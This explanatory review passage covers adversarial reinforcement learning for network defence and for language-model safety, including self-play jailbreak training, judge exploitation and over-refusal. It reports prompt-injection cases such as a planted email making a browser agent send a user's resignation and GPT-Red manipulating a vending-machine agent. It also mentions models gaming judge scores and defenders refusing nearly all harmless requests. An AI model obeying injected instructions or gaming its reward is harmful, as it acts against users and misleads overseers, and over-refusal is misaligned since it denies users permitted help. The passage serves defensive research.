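One failed attack proves little, so a serious test needs many attackers. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied how the choice of attackers affects the result. Their experiments used simulated robots and attackers that slightly distort the robots' observations, not two-player games.

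Andam and colleagues trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defence methods. Most of the settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one method did not do so against another. Testing a defender with an attacker tuned on a different one can therefore make it look safer than it is. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 attackers per agent, whereas this study used 2,328.

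They also warn against judging a policy by its average score. One robot controller had the best average over all the attackers but failed catastrophically against a few of them. For a network defender, the worst result or the average of the worst few is more informative, since a real attacker needs only one method that works.

By this standard, the tests of network defenders are limited. Potteiger and colleagues used only four training runs for each type of attacker, although their results against CARDIFF depended heavily on the attacker's reward. A large search would take a lot of computation. Testing six defence methods took Andam and colleagues about 8,300 processor-hours per robot task, and simulated networks can be slower.

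The threat may also come from agents other than the opposing player. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that never interact directly with the victims. By changing only the shared surroundings, these bystanders lowered the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the video game StarCraft II. In a network, the ordinary users whose activity sets off alerts are bystanders of this kind, and most simulators treat their behaviour as fixed.

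### An attacker that knows how the defender learns

All these tests keep the defender's policy fixed. A defender that keeps learning after deployment would be harder to target because its policy changes, but an attacker can also exploit how it learns. Suppose the defender in the guarding game always guards the host that the attacker picked last, which is the best response to that choice. An attacker that knows this rule can alternate between A and B, gaining 2 and 1 in turn. Its average gain is 1.5, more than twice the equilibrium value of 2/3.

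*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic version with three connected machines. An attack on an undefended machine succeeds with probability between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on how much the other machines support it. Defending the machine lowers this to between 0.2 and 0.5. The defender learns with a table of Q-values and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. A temperature setting controls how often it tries other actions.

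The attacker knows the game and the learning rule, and sees both players' actions, so it can keep its own copy of the defender's table and work out the probability of each defensive move. For this attacker, the table is part of the state. The game becomes a one-player problem in which an attack both does immediate damage and changes the defender's table. An attacker might accept a poor result now so that the defender learns to guard the wrong machine later.

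In 50 runs of 2,000 episodes each, this attacker earned much more reward than an ordinary Q-learning attacker did against the same defender. It also beat an attacker that knew the table but considered only the immediate reward, so planning ahead added to the benefit of knowing the table. Using a larger neural network to predict future rewards increased the gain further.

More random exploration by the defender narrowed the gap between the informed attacker and the ordinary one, but the informed attacker's total reward rose. Arslantas and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as reduced vulnerability, but the extra randomness made the defence worse overall, even though it made knowledge of the defender less valuable.

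This attacker has far more information than a real one would. The experiment also has only eight network states and a defender that updates a small table after every move. Arslantas and colleagues did not test a PPO defender, which updates a large neural network from batches of play and would be much harder to copy from outside. Freezing the policy before deployment prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also gives an attacker unlimited time to train against a fixed target.

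## From simulator to real network

PPO does not need the probabilities that govern a network as input, because the simulator already contains them. If those probabilities are wrong, PPO averages over the wrong episodes and learns a policy suited to the simulator rather than the real network. An engineer can compare a written-out model with the real network line by line. This is harder with a trained policy, because the same assumptions are encoded in the weights of a neural network.

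Suppose an alarm goes off on a server. Restoring the server loses 1 point, and leaving an intruder in place would lose 10 points over the rest of the episode. If half of the simulator's alarms are genuine, restoring gains 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points on average, so PPO learns to restore the server every time. If only one alarm in a hundred is genuine on the real network, the same policy loses an average of 0.9 points per alarm.

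*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) attributes the gap between simulator and reality to how well the simulator imitates the network and how its designers turn the defence problem into a learning task. Simulated users matter as much as simulated attackers, because a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks in ways that seriously disrupt normal traffic.

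### Why not train on the live network

Training on the network that needs defending would remove the simulator's errors, but it would take too long. In an experiment in *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), the defender acts every five seconds on an emulated network. At that pace, Le and Stadler's 4 million training steps for CAGE-2 would take 231 days. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for training because carrying out actions and collecting data on their emulated network was too slow.

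Exploration would also cause damage on a real network. An untrained CAGE-2 policy chooses its 145 actions about equally often, and 13 of them restore a machine, which wipes it. If the policy acted every five seconds, it would wipe a machine about once a minute.

Finally, real attacks are too rare to train on. In a network with one serious intrusion a month, collecting the 100 attack episodes that Le and Stadler use in a single round of training would take more than eight years.

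### Eleven common faults

Since the evidence has to come from simulators and testbeds, it matters how carefully researchers use them. McFadden and colleagues screened 1,603 papers by topic and by venue or citations, and kept 66 published between 2018 and 2025. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 methodological faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present | Total |
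|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration that training had converged | 42.4% | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| Missing training settings | 31.8% | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 66.7% |
| Partial observability left unaddressed | 30.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Incomplete description of the learning problem | 6.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| No allowance for change over time | 34.9% | 19.7% | 54.5% |
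| Gains that may not come from the learned policy | 22.7% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% | 40.9% |
| Learning problem that misrepresents the security task | 25.8% | 9.1% | 34.9% |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in deployment | 15.2% | 13.6% | 28.8% |

The average of 5.8 includes partial faults. Counting only the clear cases, the papers had about three faults each.

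The rates are only a rough guide to research on attackers and defenders. Seven of the 66 papers cover autonomous network defence and six cover penetration testing, while 30 cover detecting intrusions or creating inputs that evade detection. The review also excludes multi-agent learning and purely game-theoretic work, so it omits most studies that train both sides together.

### Training settings and turn order

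McFadden and colleagues ran experiments to show how much such faults can matter. They trained PPO defenders in MiniCAGE with the default settings of a popular software library and with three variants that each changed one setting, either the learning rate, the discount factor or the clip. They trained 20 defenders per version for 2.5 million steps each.

The final scores differed greatly between versions. The version with the default settings and the one with the changed clip had roughly levelled off by the end of training, but the other two were still improving. Reporting only the final scores would therefore mean comparing finished policies with unfinished ones.

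Reporting a single run can also mislead. After 500,000 steps, a defender at the upper end of the confidence interval for the changed learning rate would have looked second best of the four, although the average for that setting was lower. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Le and Stadler used four runs, and Potteiger and colleagues used four for each type of attacker.

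Another experiment changed only who moves first. In CAGE-2 the defender always acts before the attacker in each step, an order that Le and Stadler admit "may look strange". McFadden and colleagues trained defenders with each order and with a random one, then tested each defender under all three:

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
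|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

When the attacker moved first, the score of the defender trained with the usual CAGE-2 turn order fell from −17.2 to −72.7. The drop was similar to the one after a switch to an unfamiliar attack script, even though the network, the attacker and the available actions had not changed. Real attackers don't take turns, so a policy that relies on either order depends on a feature found only in the simulator.

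Surprisingly, defenders trained with the attacker moving first scored better under random order (−18.3) than defenders trained on random order (−24.6). Training under the less favourable rule may be a better safeguard than training on a mixture, though the evidence is one experiment in one simulator.

A third experiment tested how training in an oversimplified environment affects agents that learn to find flaws in web applications. Agents trained only on applications without input filtering found 88.7% of the flaws in similar applications but 29.8% in applications with filtering. Adding filtered applications to the training raised the share found in filtered applications only to 41.1%. Both kinds of agent found almost 89% of the flaws in unfiltered applications, so a test on those alone would not have distinguished them.

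### Speed and fidelity

Researchers accept these risks because simple simulators are fast. Du and Kiekintveld describe the options as a ladder. Abstract simulators are at the bottom. They need little compute per simulation step but have little realism. Emulations are in the middle. The production network is at the top, where everything is real and every experiment can cause harm.

Simulators leave out much of the detail of a real network. Nyberg and colleagues' comparison of simulators notes that Yawning Titan has only one kind of machine, and a defender can see only whether each machine is compromised. CyberWheel also gives defenders one signal per machine, an alert from a detector, and they can only add or remove decoys. The fourth CAGE challenge has two signals, one for a malicious process and one for a connection from an attacker. According to Du and Kiekintveld, none of the main simulators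 combines login delays, real chains of exploits and realistic user traffic.

Some of the missing details can change which defender is best. Nyberg and colleagues trained defenders in their own simulator, based on data from an emulated network, and compared them with a simple hand-written rule. The rule had the lowest costs when there were no false or missed alerts, but one of the trained defenders did better than the rule when alerts were noisy. The trained defenders performed much worse against a trained attacker than against the scripted ones.

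Timing is another such detail. On Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network, rebooting a machine takes 2 to 6 seconds, while isolating it takes less than one. Their defender learned to isolate machines rather than reboot them when the two options were otherwise equally good. It could not have learned this in a simulator where every action takes one step.

Hammar compromises by measuring a few important quantities in an emulation and building them into a fast simulator, as in the intrusion-timing game, but the researcher still has to decide what to measure.

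### Moving a policy to another simulator

Researchers can easily study the transfer problem by moving a policy from one simulator to another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker with PPO in CyberWheel, then ran it without retraining in NetSecGame, which is similar to CyberWheel, and CyberBattleSim, which is less similar.

The simulators describe machines and actions differently, so Saika and colleagues wrote a translation layer. It converts every observation into a common description of how far the attack on each machine has progressed. The policy picks a machine to work on next, and the layer turns this choice into an action the simulator accepts. Another version adds an encoder, a small neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. The encoder learns from random play and needs no rewards from the new simulator.

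These are the results for NetSecGame, with three random seeds and 500 episodes for each:

| Version | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | not tested | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The nearly perfect attacker policy kept some of its skill, but it won less than half as often in a simulator that Saika and colleagues chose as the easier case. They credit the encoder with reducing the gap in win rates between the two simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, but the gap shrank because the attacker won less often in CyberWheel. Its win rate in NetSecGame did not improve.

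The encoder mattered much more in CyberBattleSim, where the attacker had to take over eight machines. With translation alone, the attacker did nothing, because the same inputs meant different things in the two simulators. It took over no machines, while random play averaged 2.6. With the encoder, it won all 20 test episodes. A policy can therefore fail completely in a new environment for reasons that have little to do with its learned strategy.

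Saika and colleagues also tried the transferred attackers on emulated machines. The attackers chose each action about as often as policies trained for that environment did, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085 (0 would mean identical frequencies). This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because similar choices do not guarantee successful attacks. Saika and colleagues leave the full emulation results to later work.

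### Tests on emulated and physical networks

Defence policies are usually transferred from a simulator to an emulator. According to Du and Kiekintveld, CybORG's developers found early on that policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator.

Other groups have trained defenders directly on small emulated networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) discusses five such papers. All five used fewer than ten machines and assumed the network would never change. In one, the attacker was the only user, so there was no ordinary activity to set off false alerts.

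Nyberg and colleagues' own test was much larger. They trained defenders in the MAL Simulator and then had them defend 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Simulated users did office work while an automated attacker tried to reach its targets. Each test lasted two hours, about as long as the attacker needed when the network was undefended. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

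Their defenders treat the network as a set of related objects, much like a database, and process it with a graph neural network. The policy takes each object's type and connections as input, so it does not need retraining when someone adds or removes a machine.

One of the trained defenders consistently had lower total costs than a hand-written rule and kept the attacker from completing its attack. The rule also stopped the attacker, but it caused a lot of unnecessary disruption by responding to every alert. Five people with experience in analysing logs did the same task and had the lowest costs, mainly because they were better at recognising false alerts.

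This is stronger evidence of transfer than agreement between two simulators. The learned policy remained useful with real software, real alert rules and a network several times larger than in the earlier tests. The comparison with people also matters, because a rule that reacts to everything is easy to beat. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the method still needs significant work before it is practical.

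The UK defence research programme tested a defender on physical equipment, including sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. The defender trained in an abstract simulation and then faced a real attack on this equipment. It mostly blocked specific connections from the affected machines, and the researchers considered its responses comparable to a human defender's. They gave examples of suitable decisions rather than a success rate, so the trial shows that the whole process can work but not how reliably it does.

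### Planning with a causal model

One alternative to model-free training is to write down how the network works and plan with that model during the attack. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, did this with a method called C-POMCP. Before every move, it works as follows:

1. It estimates the hidden state of the network with a set of particles, much as BF-PPO does.
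2. It builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is a defender action or an observation.
3. It cuts off branches that the causal model marks as useless, such as starting a decoy that is already running or restoring a machine that is probably healthy.
4. It simulates many futures along the remaining branches and chooses the action with the best average result.

While it builds the tree, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

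average reward so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to this branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the program has rarely tried, so it doesn't give up on an action after one unlucky simulation.

Pruning useless branches shrank the tree by about 90% to 95%. The table gives average scores over 100 steps. The last column is for an attacker that is B-line or Meander with equal probability.

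| Method | Computation | B-line | Meander | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF | 2,000 minutes of training | −13.7 | −17.2 | −15.3 |
| C-POMCP | 1 second per move | −17.4 | −16.3 | −16.9 |
| C-POMCP | 15 seconds per move | −13.0 | −15.9 | −14.4 |
| Same search without causal pruning | 15 seconds per move | −30.9 | −45.2 | −38.0 |

C-POMCP's causal pruning clearly helped, but with 15 seconds per move its averages were only slightly better than CARDIFF's. The comparison used only three random seeds, and the differences are smaller than the spread of the results, so a tie is the safer conclusion.

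C-POMCP performed far better than CARDIFF when the network layout changed. Hammar and colleagues rearranged the user and enterprise subnets at the start of every episode. CARDIFF's average score against B-line fell to −429, while C-POMCP, with 30 seconds per move, scored −13.3, the same as on the original network. CARDIFF's performance dropped similarly in Ramamurthy and Dhir's tests, so a graph-based policy might have been a stronger comparison here.

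Hammar and colleagues prove that C-POMCP approaches an optimal strategy as search time and the number of particles grow. The proof assumes that the program identifies useless branches exactly. Doing so is PSPACE-hard, so the version they tested uses an approximation, and the guarantee does not fully cover it.

The larger limitation is the planner's model, which Hammar and colleagues built from the source code of CAGE-2. The planner therefore works with nearly the same rules as the simulator used to test it. No equivalent source code exists for a real attacker's behaviour. A planner with a wrong model would choose actions by simulating unrealistic futures, much as PPO learns from unrealistic episodes when its simulator is wrong. The planner's errors would be easier to correct, though, because an engineer could change the model without training a new policy.

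### Learning a world model during training

Du and Kiekintveld avoid both the simulator and the hand-written model. Their defender, FOE-Dreamer, trains on an emulated network of eight machines and learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays one episode on each of eight copies of the network.
2. The program updates the world model to fit everything recorded so far.
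3. The policy plays many imagined episodes, up to 30 steps long, inside the world model.
4. The program improves the policy using the imagined results.

The defender can thus train extensively without touching the real network. Du and Kiekintveld also divide the world model into parts, including one that tracks the effects of the defender's own actions and another that tracks ordinary user activity. A separate neural network predicts the attacker's next action. This separation is meant to prevent the defender's actions from being credited or blamed for alerts that a user caused.

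Training lasted three days. At one step every five seconds, eight copies can produce at most about 415,000 steps in that time. The actual number was lower because each network reset took 35 to 90 seconds. The maximum is roughly a tenth of the number of steps BF-PPO used on CAGE-2, but the two tasks are too different to treat this as a measured reduction in training steps.

The test used two scripted attackers. One withdraws from a machine at the first sign of a decoy, and the other carries on if the target seems valuable. These are the average scores over five training runs:

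| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| World model without the two additions | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| No action | −178 | −285 |

Rainbow and IQN are model-free methods based on deep Q-learning. FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow, and a little under half of that improvement came from the basic world model. The rest came from separating out user activity and predicting the attacker.

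Du and Kiekintveld did not test PPO, so their comparison does not establish that a world model beats it. The comparison also favours FOE-Dreamer, whose attacker predictor learned from a record of the attacker's actions that the model-free methods did not have. The defender needs this record only during training, but on a production network nobody could supply it for an unknown intruder. Neither attacker changed between training and testing.

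After three days, Rainbow had beaten the hand-written rules against both attackers, even though model-free learning is supposed to need too much experience for this setting. Model-free training in an emulation therefore seems feasible on a small enough network, though less efficient.

FOE-Dreamer also made mistakes. Against the opportunistic attacker, it sometimes used up its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. Against the cautious attacker, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines before it had identified which attacker it faced. Du and Kiekintveld leave larger networks and the move to a production network to future work.

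### Where model-free training still wins

A trained policy chooses actions much faster than a planner. Hammar and colleagues report that CARDIFF takes about 0.0001 seconds per action, whereas their planner typically takes about 10 seconds. At 15 seconds per action, the planner needs 25 minutes for a 100-step episode. CARDIFF's 2,000 minutes of training therefore save time overall after about 80 episodes, provided that the network stays the same.

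Model-free training also needs less knowledge of the network's structure. Without the causal model, Hammar and colleagues' tree search did far worse than CARDIFF, even with 30 seconds per move. The UK programme found a similar advantage over hand-written rules. When its researchers gave the defender more actions in a simple scenario, a PPO policy soon performed almost perfectly, while adapting the rules would have taken too much work.

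BF-PPO, which adds a belief filter to PPO, scored about as well as the planner against B-line and better against Meander. However, the filter relies on a simulator during play, so these results also support using a model when a good one is available.

Language models are another possible replacement. Researchers had already tried them on CAGE-2 by October 2024, when Hammar and colleagues wrote that the best scores still came from deep reinforcement learning, with PPO-based methods in the lead. This is weak evidence about which would score higher today, because it was a ranking of published entries rather than a controlled comparison, and language models have improved enormously since then. PPO policies are probably still faster and cheaper to run, since most are very small neural networks.

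### Operational use

Rice and colleagues knew of no learned policy that protects a production network. Du and Kiekintveld's "operational network" is an emulation with scripted users and attackers.

Public research programmes have mainly produced simulators, published methods and demonstrations. The US defence agency DARPA funded both the causal planner and BF-PPO through its CASTLE programme. The UK programme reported in 2024 that most of its research was still in simulators. In one of its projects, defenders of a simulated ship control system developed winning strategies more than 95% of the time, even when they saw only 75% of the alerts. In another, a defender trained on nine machines won 88.4% of its episodes on a network of 50, although the researchers called this result indicative.

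The UK programme planned to put at least three of its designs on virtual networks or realistic hardware within a year. Its researchers expected that people would have to stay involved in any safety-critical military use, partly so that operators could learn to trust the system.

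## Language models as attackers and defenders

Trained attackers already help to shape commercial products when the target is a language model instead of a network. One reason is that the target is software, so a laboratory can attack a copy of its own model as often as it likes. The attacker therefore trains against the real defender, although the emails and web pages around that model may be simulated. The two fields have also begun to overlap. Lanier and colleagues tested their payoff sampling on a simulated network whose hosts are language-model agents.

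### A contest played in text

In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The defender should refuse jailbreaks and ignore injected instructions, but still help with ordinary requests. The parts of the learning problem are as follows:

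- The *state* is the attacker's goal, the conversation so far and, for a model that uses tools, the files, pages and accounts it can reach.
- An *observation* is the text that a player can read. The defender sees the attacker's message but not the goal behind it.
- An *action* is a message. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the message's probability is the product of the token probabilities.
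- An *episode* can be a single attack and reply, a longer conversation, or an agent's whole task.
- The *reward* usually comes from a judge, which is another language model or a classifier that reads the exchange.

The transition function T now includes the probability of every reply the opponent might give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody can list all their probabilities, even for a model whose parameters are public. An attacker may also have access to its target only through a company's interface and see only the replies. The policy gradient can still be estimated, because the opponent's probabilities drop out of it, as they did for the network defender.

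### One model on both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model as both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a plain harmful or harmless request, and the same model then answers it as the defender. A classifier decides whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender earns points for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The updates use a variant of PPO that keeps the clipping but has no value function.

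Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified zero-sum version of this game. If a plain refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less, then no prompt can bring the defender's average score below 0 at equilibrium. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least 0, and the attacker would switch to any prompt that brought the score lower. The guarantee therefore covers even prompts that the attacker never uses. But it requires an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues admit is hard to reach, and it only guarantees that answers are safe according to the judge.

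The practical results are more modest. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter model 74.2% of the time. Self-play lowered this to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a defender trained against a fixed set of attacks.

### Separate models and pairs of answers

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because it lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects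 a harmless one.

The main version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). A model writes two messages, and the judge picks the better one instead of giving each a score. If w is the preferred message and l is the other, training reduces

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model. This makes w more likely relative to l. The number β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. No advantage estimate is needed.

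Paulus and colleagues show that the game has a unique equilibrium if each player can set its probabilities separately for every text. The defender reads the attack before answering, so its best answer to a given message doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. This avoids the circling of the guarding game, in which neither player sees the other's choice. But the argument has two gaps. A neural network can't adjust its answer to one message without affecting its answers to others, and the equilibrium answer may depend on the original request, which a real defender doesn't see.

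AdvGame did well with DPO but not with GRPO, the PPO variant without a value function. Paulus and colleagues report that GRPO was unstable and gave the defender lower rewards. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against the GRPO defender and 4.7% against the DPO one. They add that better hyperparameter tuning or better rewards might close the gap.

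The paper's results suggest that the judge caused much of this difference. The GRPO version used a judge that scores one answer at a time. When the DPO version used such scores, its HarmBench figure rose to 14.1%, about the same as GRPO's.

### Making GRPO work

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to GRPO with a method called AdvGRPO, which divides the reward into separate channels. One measures how far the defender's answer serves the harmful goal, and the defender receives the opposite of this score. Another checks that the attacker's message is still about the original goal. A third penalises attackers that reason before writing if their reasoning turns into a refusal. The defender also has a helpfulness channel for harmless requests.

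When channels are added directly, the one with the widest spread dominates the total. Suppose four messages score 0, 0, 1 and 1 for success and 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 for staying on topic. The totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.7 and 1.9, so they depend almost entirely on success. Before adding the channels, AdvGRPO subtracts each one's average and divides by its standard deviation. The success scores become −1, −1, 1 and 1, the topic scores become −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the equally weighted totals are −2, 0, 0 and 2. A successful message that strays from the topic now scores the same as an on-topic message that fails.

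Training starts with the attacker alone. It first learns to succeed with a single message, then in conversations where it can adapt to each reply. For joint training, an attacker already trained on single messages faces a defender, and the two take turns updating. If both start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then has few successes to learn from.

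The best attacker succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90% of one set of harmful goals and 91% of another. Before training, the same attacker model succeeded on 59.1% and 60.0% when allowed several turns, and on 23.3% and 33.0% when allowed one. Much of the final success rate therefore comes from allowing several turns. The trained attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had not trained against. Models that had their safety training undone but were not trained to attack were much weaker attackers, so willingness to cause harm does not by itself account for the trained attacker's success.

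The results for defenders are harder to compare. The table gives percentages for the same 7-billion-parameter defender, including the original model as each research group measured it:

| Defender | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, measured by Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 82.8 |
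| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 81.2 |
| Original, measured by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 | 85.9 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 93.6 |

AdvGRPO's reported advantage over AdvGame and Self-RedTeam in refusing fewer harmless requests is probably due to a difference in measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from the earlier paper, but the two groups' figures for the original model differ by 13 points on the same test. In AdvGame's own evaluation, the share of harmless requests answered fell by only 1.2 points.

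AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench but is clearly behind on WildJailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in the first version of their abstract that their defenders outperform the baselines, but described the defenders as competitive in the October 2026 revision.

The paper also doesn't explain the earlier instability. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the separate normalisation, the longer turns between updates and the attacker's head start, one at a time, and training stayed stable each time. Each removal raised the average rate of successful attacks. On WildJailbreak, for example, the rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the head start. With three runs per version and a standard deviation of 16.9 points, that difference could be due to chance.

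### Attackers that test commercial products

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's web browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because success may come only after a long series of steps.

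The attacker found ways to divert the agent into harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that human testers had not reported. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. The company still expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved.

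OpenAI followed this in July 2026 with GPT-Red, which learned by playing against many defender models that were training at the same time. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. The requirement to finish the task matters because a defender could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing.

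When tested on scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the report.

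OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct injections, the new model had a sixth as many failures as an earlier model, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. A class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6.

How safe GPT-5.6 looks depends on which attacks are counted. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports a rate just under 23% for GPT-Red's strongest attacks, down from more than 90% on an older GPT-5. The 0.05% figure is an average per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%.

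GPT-Red had also finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so these scores, like KEEP's after its retraining, are against a fixed opponent. Wallace expects each more robust model to provide better training for the next attacker.

Anthropic has trained the defender in a similar way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company exposed its Claude models to injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported a 31.5% attack success rate against its newest model in a browser before safeguards engaged. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta gave no comparable figure.

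The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser figures of 31.5% and zero may come from different set-ups, so training alone may not explain the fall.

### Judges with blind spots

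A network simulator records whether the attacker controls a server, but a judge has to decide from text whether an answer is harmful, and a model in training can learn to earn higher rewards from the judge without becoming safer. In AdvGame, when a judge that scored single answers replaced one that compared pairs, rewards during training looked better, but the rate of successful attacks on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to models exploiting the scores, though they don't claim that comparing pairs is always better.

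Liu and colleagues address the same concern about Self-RedTeam with three checks. A defender trained with a different judge still improved on tests scored by the original one. Attack success also fell in tests with unrelated judges, and the defender improved on benchmarks with their own labels. These results are good evidence that the defender did not just learn the quirks of one judge, but they cannot rule out a blind spot that all the judges share.

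*ARES*, a paper from Amazon, searches for attacks that make the language model give a harmful answer and its reward model miss it. A reward model that misses harmful answers cannot train the language model to avoid them, so *ARES* first retrains the reward model on these cases and then uses it to train the language model.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker that finds one reliable trick gains little by looking for another. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that automated attackers tended to be varied or effective, but rarely both. Their method separates the choice of goals from the search for attacks, so the variety does not depend on the attacker.

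Updating the defender during training also helps keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because the defender learned to resist whatever had worked before. *Active Attacks* does this more simply by periodically giving the target more safety training, so that old attacks stop earning rewards.

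Despite joint training, AdvGRPO's attackers still settled on a few similar pretexts. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, which had greatly helped PPO in board games. It made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a larger bonus produced incoherent text. The bonus encourages unusual words, which an attacker can use without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies directly. They suspect that the narrow range of attacks is why their defender still failed on 24% of prompts in a collection of older public jailbreaks, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame's.

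### Defenders that refuse too much

Refusing a harmless request is the same kind of error as restoring a healthy machine. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a competing safety method almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam avoided this on the same model. Its private reasoning step seems to matter, because the model answered 93.6% of harmless requests written to look suspicious with it and 52.8% without it.

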